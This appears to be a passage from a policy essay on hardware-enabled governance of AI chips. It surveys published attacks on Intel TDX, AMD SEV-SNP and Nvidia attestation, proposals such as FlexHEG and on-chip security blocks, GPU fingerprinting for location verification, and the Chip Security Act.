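In September 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported DDRop, a hardware attack that breaks the memory protection of both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP by silently dropping writes to memory. The old data stays in place and is still correctly encrypted, so encryption alone can't show that it is out of date. The original SGX checked for outdated data, but this check meant it could support much less memory.

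### What happened to Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia's protection relies on a confidential virtual machine, and TEE.fail could already forge Intel's report about that machine. The attack then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as the attacker's own. Two applications built on dstack, a tool for running software inside Intel TDX, accepted the result while their work ran with no TEE protection. The attack did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip or read a GPU's memory.

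The GPU's report was therefore authentic, but it described a GPU in another machine. The report was not reliably linked to the computer doing the work, so a verifier that checked only Nvidia's signature would not have detected the problem. This attack is narrower than a break of the GPU itself, and a system that reliably tied each GPU to its host might prevent it. But an owner could pass Nvidia's attestation in these systems without attacking the GPU, which is the harder target.

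Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, can encrypt the links between chips. With H100s, the system treated those links as private, and a customer who wanted confidential computing on several chips had to take the whole connected group. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 chips. Encryption covered data and commands passing between the main processor and the GPUs, as well as traffic between the GPUs. Running language models was 1–3% slower with well-configured software, but 30–40% slower with some standard settings. Training on all eight chips was 10–13% slower. The paper did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

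Blackwell still depends on the main processor. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the host can divide eight B300 GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. The host also launches the virtual machines, assigns the GPUs and runs the control software for the switches that connect them. The customer can check the GPUs' confidential mode and the state of the connections, but relies on TDX for protection on the processor. Encrypting the links between GPUs does not stop someone with a stolen Intel key from forging the TDX report.

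### How quickly repairs arrive

A fix may have to pass through several companies before it reaches a machine. After Plundervolt, Intel wrote the microcode, but motherboard makers had to supply new versions of the BIOS, the software that starts a computer. In 2020, months after Intel's announcement, Chen and colleagues installed the latest BIOS on their three test machines, and two of the machines still allowed software to lower the voltage.

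StackWarp is a flaw in an AMD processor feature that speeds up a routine part of running programs. CISPA, the German research centre that found it, reported in *StackWarp* (2026) that the flaw threatens the integrity of confidential virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025, six months before the public announcement.

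The fixes for two later AMD flaws, Mior and Skyfall, had a slower rollout. AMD dated them August 12, 2026, but The Hacker News reported that the company planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers would then have to get the update from their server maker.

Software and firmware flaws can be as serious as hardware flaws until they are fixed. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that misdirects memory traffic inside AMD processors as they start up. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack let a malicious host read and alter protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, with a 100% success rate and no physical access.

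An owner who wants to defeat the protection has no reason to install a fix, so the verifier has to refuse attestation reports from outdated machines. This is why the reports include firmware versions. Refusing them only works if the flaw has not exposed a secret that lets the owner forge the version.

| Where the flaw lies | Attack | Access needed | What it exposed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
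| Updatable code or settings | Foreshadow (2018) | Software | Enclave memory and Intel attestation keys | Microcode and system updates, then new keys |
| Updatable code or settings | Plundervolt (2019) | Administrator software | Keys inside enclaves | BIOS and microcode updates |
| Updatable code or settings | StackWarp (2026) | Host software | Integrity of AMD virtual machines | Patches for server chips from July 2025 |
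| Hardware | SEVered (2018) | Host software | A virtual machine's entire memory | New processors with SEV-SNP |
| Hardware | VoltPillager (2020) | Physical, about $30 | Keys inside enclaves | None planned by Intel |
| Hardware | AMD voltage faults (2021) | Physical, about $40 | Root secret behind attestation keys | New chip design |
| Hardware | Milan fuse attack (2026) | Host software | Root secret behind attestation keys | None for a chip whose secret has leaked |
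| Hardware | TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel certification key | New memory encryption circuits |

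## How the record entered the debate on AI chips, 2024 to 2026

Supporters and sceptics of on-chip mechanisms agree on much of this record. In January 2024, well before TEE.fail, CNAS wrote that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It wanted companies to harden them before anyone relied on them for export control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a similar warning from RAND, a research institute, that Nvidia's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The two sides disagree about whether purpose-built hardware could do better and about how much protection is enough.

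CNAS's answer depends on how adversarial the chip's owner is. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner will not spend or risk much on an attack. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will spend heavily but must avoid being caught. An openly adversarial owner does not need to avoid being caught. CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates that add a simple operating licence to chips bound for places with a high smuggling risk. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, followed by hardware that resists tampering without the help of inspectors. Meanwhile, the government would pay outsiders to look for flaws, and would allow exports to more hostile settings as the security features improved.

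CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites the same range and adds another four years before enough chips in use would have the features. This timeline starts only when the firms commit to the work. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip counting of operations among ideas without a working prototype.

### The comparison with copy protection

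Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a tool of AI policy, has urged people to temper their enthusiasm for hardware-enabled mechanisms. Ansari quotes two papers that Heim co-wrote. One said detailed verification of a customer's workload was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though confidential computing was getting closer to allowing it. The other called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

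Some security researchers liken on-chip governance to copy protection for films and games. In both cases a company sells a device and tries to keep the buyer from controlling it fully, as broadcasters did with pay-TV cards. The attacker's position is similar, but the consequences of a break can differ. Once somebody has decrypted a film, everyone can have a copy at almost no cost, whereas an owner who disables the licence check on one AI chip gains the use of only that chip and may have to repeat the work on the next. A signing key can be copied as easily as a film, so the comparison fits a failure of attestation better than it fits tampering with a single chip.

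### Sealed enclosures and scattered switches

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed hardware designed for governance rather than adapted from cloud computing. Their design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. According to Ansari's account, this "guarantee processor" monitors all instructions and data going to and from the chip. It can count operations, record which data went into training and enforce an operating licence. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

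The closest precedent is the IBM 4758, whose enclosure Anderson's group never got through, but an AI chip gives off far more heat. A server version of the H100 can use 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Whatever carries it out has to cross the tamper-sensing layer without giving an attacker a way in.

Bandwidth is the other obstacle. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so a slow guarantee processor would leave expensive hardware idle. Ansari notes that the published designs do not address this slowdown. It could exceed the 10–13% that Asad and Grunseid measured in training for encryption alone, because a guarantee processor would also have to examine the traffic. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and thought a high standard of physical protection could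 take several years.

In 2025 James Petrie, first author on the FlexHEG report, published a design that needs no enclosure. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Every block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. To renew it, the block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence for that number. The block then checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If the allowance runs out, the block disrupts the logic it controls and the chip stops working properly.

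Ansari puts the size of a block at about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would have to be larger, because defences against fault injection and side channels also take up space. But even blocks ten times the size would use only about 5% of the chip, so their lack of a protective shell is a more serious problem than their size.

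The design has an important advantage over attestation, because checking a signature requires only a public key. An owner who reads everything stored in a block still can't sign a licence, and would have to alter the circuits or make the check malfunction in block after block. However, all the blocks share the same design, so a logical flaw in one would be present in every block on every chip, which would make it a class break.

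### How many chips a state would have to alter

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for weak firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-resourced groups outside government can also use power analysis and voltage faults, but only on selected chips. States can rewire a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam or reconstruct the whole design. Ansari argues that "these attacks do not scale", because altering thousands of chips individually would be "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". Ansari sees a larger danger in a state inserting a backdoor during design or manufacturing, which would then be present in every chip produced.

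Whether thousands of chips are too many depends on what the state wants to do with them. The strict limit in the draft treaty that Gloria Z discusses is 10^24 operations. If each chip ran constantly at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in training, 100 chips would reach that limit in about 116 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 3,200 chips for a year. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting, and at 40% of full speed, finishing in the same time would take 250 chips for the first job and 8,000 for the second.

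A state laboratory that can alter one chip can probably alter a hundred. Whether it can alter 3,200 depends mostly on how long each chip takes. A laboratory with twenty workstations would need 320 days if each workstation finished a chip every two days, but it would finish only about 240 chips in a year if each took a month. Researchers have not shown where a modern AI chip falls in this range, and a chip with 10,000 security blocks could take much longer.

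*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Even at ten a day, altering them all would take more than 120 years. Ansari's argument is therefore strong for a state that wants to unlock all its smuggled chips, but weak for one that wants to hide a single project just above a treaty limit.

It is weaker still for stolen keys. With the Intel key stolen in TEE.fail, the researchers could have forged reports from any number of nonexistent machines, and a verifier that checked only signatures could have accepted them. The 2026 attack on AMD's Milan processors needed only software, so an owner could in principle automate it across a data centre.

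The usual reply is to give every chip its own key. If the regulator also keeps a register of every chip sold, a forged report has to carry the identity of a registered chip, and an owner who wants to hide 3,200 chips needs 3,200 keys. This restores much of the scaling argument, provided each extraction is slow. It does not protect against someone who has the manufacturer's certifying key.

Revoking a stolen key can limit the damage, but only after the regulator learns of the theft. University researchers publish their attacks, but a state would keep quiet and might use a stolen key for years. A careful verifier could still notice two machines answering with the same key. If the flaw affects every chip of one model, the regulator must either reject the whole model, which penalises honest owners, or continue to accept reports that it knows some owners can forge.

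### Evidence that somebody tampered

Ansari doesn't expect to stop a state from breaking into its own chips, and so proposes that tampering by states should leave evidence. The proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Inspectors of AI chips could compare the hardware with a register, or cut up a few chips and examine their circuits.

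Inspectors with access to a data centre may need to sample only a small share of its chips to have a good chance of including an altered one. Suppose the data centre has 10,000 chips and its owner has altered 100 of them. If inspectors pick 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. This helps only if they can recognise the alteration and the owner has not had time to swap the chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that the "periodic" audits allowed for in American legislation must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because owners could otherwise move the evidence.

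Nobody can carry out such an inspection of smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre unless China agrees. Tamper evidence is therefore much more useful under a treaty that provides for inspections than under export controls, which the importing state has not agreed to.

Some attacks may also leave no marks on the chip. An owner could unplug the device used in TEE.fail before inspectors arrived. Ansari's standard suits attacks that cut into a chip or rewire it. Evidence of stolen keys would have to come from elsewhere, such as duplicate reports or electricity use that does not match the declared work.

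### Hardware that outsiders cannot check

In a June 2026 post, Gloria Z treats the individual attacks as the easier part of the problem, calling TEE security issues "numerous and fixable" and arguing that years of testing by friendly attackers, with more openness from manufacturers, could build confidence. Capable AI systems would help attackers, but would also speed up the search for flaws. This optimism applies to future designs. Intel cannot repair the memory encryption in processors it has already sold, so a treaty may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

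Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. With open-source software, an inspector can read the code, build the program and check that its hash matches the one in an attestation report. Chips offer no equivalent check, so a buyer cannot easily confirm that the circuits match the published design or that the factory added nothing. A government could send its own auditors to the factory, but every other party would have to trust those auditors.

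Keys pose a similar problem, because examining a finished chip cannot show whether a copy of its secret key exists elsewhere. A perfect enclosure would not have stopped GCHQ from stealing SIM card keys from Gemalto.

Gloria Z's suggested remedies include open chip designs. Two open security-component projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, already supply parts of commercial products, and Petrie and colleagues recommended both for the guarantee processor. Open designs would let rival governments examine the same plans, but the governments would still need a way to check that the factory followed them. Another option is to derive a chip's identity from random variations in its manufacture, so that no company has to create and load a key. Commercial demand for private AI services pays for some of this work, but Gloria Z observes that companies gain little from making those services withstand a government.

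### Location and attestation in a circle

After TEE.fail, defenders of TEEs increasingly relied on knowing that a machine was in a secure building. But in location checks for AI chips, the regulator uses the chip's key to learn where the chip is. If the key is safe only in a trusted building, the regulator must already know that the chip is in one before it can trust the key to establish the chip's location.

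A regulator checking on a suspected smuggler cannot escape this circle by trusting the operator, as a cloud customer can. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, said that authenticated network connections could make timing checks work, but that spoofing is possible once somebody puts the system in a private data centre.

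In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to verify a chip's location without relying on a key. Their method makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they arrive, which varies from chip to chip because no two GPUs are physically identical. Before a sale, the regulator would record each chip's results for many random inputs. Later it would send the chip one of those inputs and time the answer.

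In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. Tee and Happel do not yet know whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature, or whether a larger population would contain near-duplicates.

Timing may be a harder problem than identification. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while signal travel times to different countries can differ by only milliseconds. An owner who made the calculation 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres and back through optical fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the calculation or simulate the chip, and want further attempts to break the method before anyone deploys it. The method no longer relies on an owner being unable to extract a key, but for now it assumes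 that the owner can't imitate the chip or do the calculation faster.

### The smuggler and the state in Washington

CSET had a more modest purpose in its September 2026 report, which was to find ways to catch smugglers. It recommended timing checks run by a trusted third party, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that the aim was to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Across more than ten million scenarios that CSET simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did.

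The adversary in this analysis is mostly commercial. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale. A reseller who has to extract a key from every chip and run a relay in the approved country faces new costs and new chances of being caught. TEE.fail doesn't refute this argument, but its attack equipment costs under $1,000, so the added cost is smaller than it might have seemed. A state could also extract the keys for smugglers in its own laboratory and send them to relays abroad.

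The Chip Security Act has a similar target. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required chipmakers to build in location verification before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The looser version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would let the Commerce Department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including on-site audits. The department would have up to a year to require a mechanism that reliably detects illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law. That wording leaves little room for enclosures or security blocks that still need years of development.

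The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing. Both statements concern whether a company can build the mechanism, not the harder question of whether the mechanism would survive an attack by a government.

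On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is one of the three bills and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress was due to release the text within days, so the Act was close to passage but not yet law.

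Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The Chip Security Act can succeed if it exposes enough resellers in places where the United States or its partners can investigate them. But an operating licence would have to keep working after smugglers had delivered the chip to China, where government engineers could spend as long as they liked trying to bypass it.
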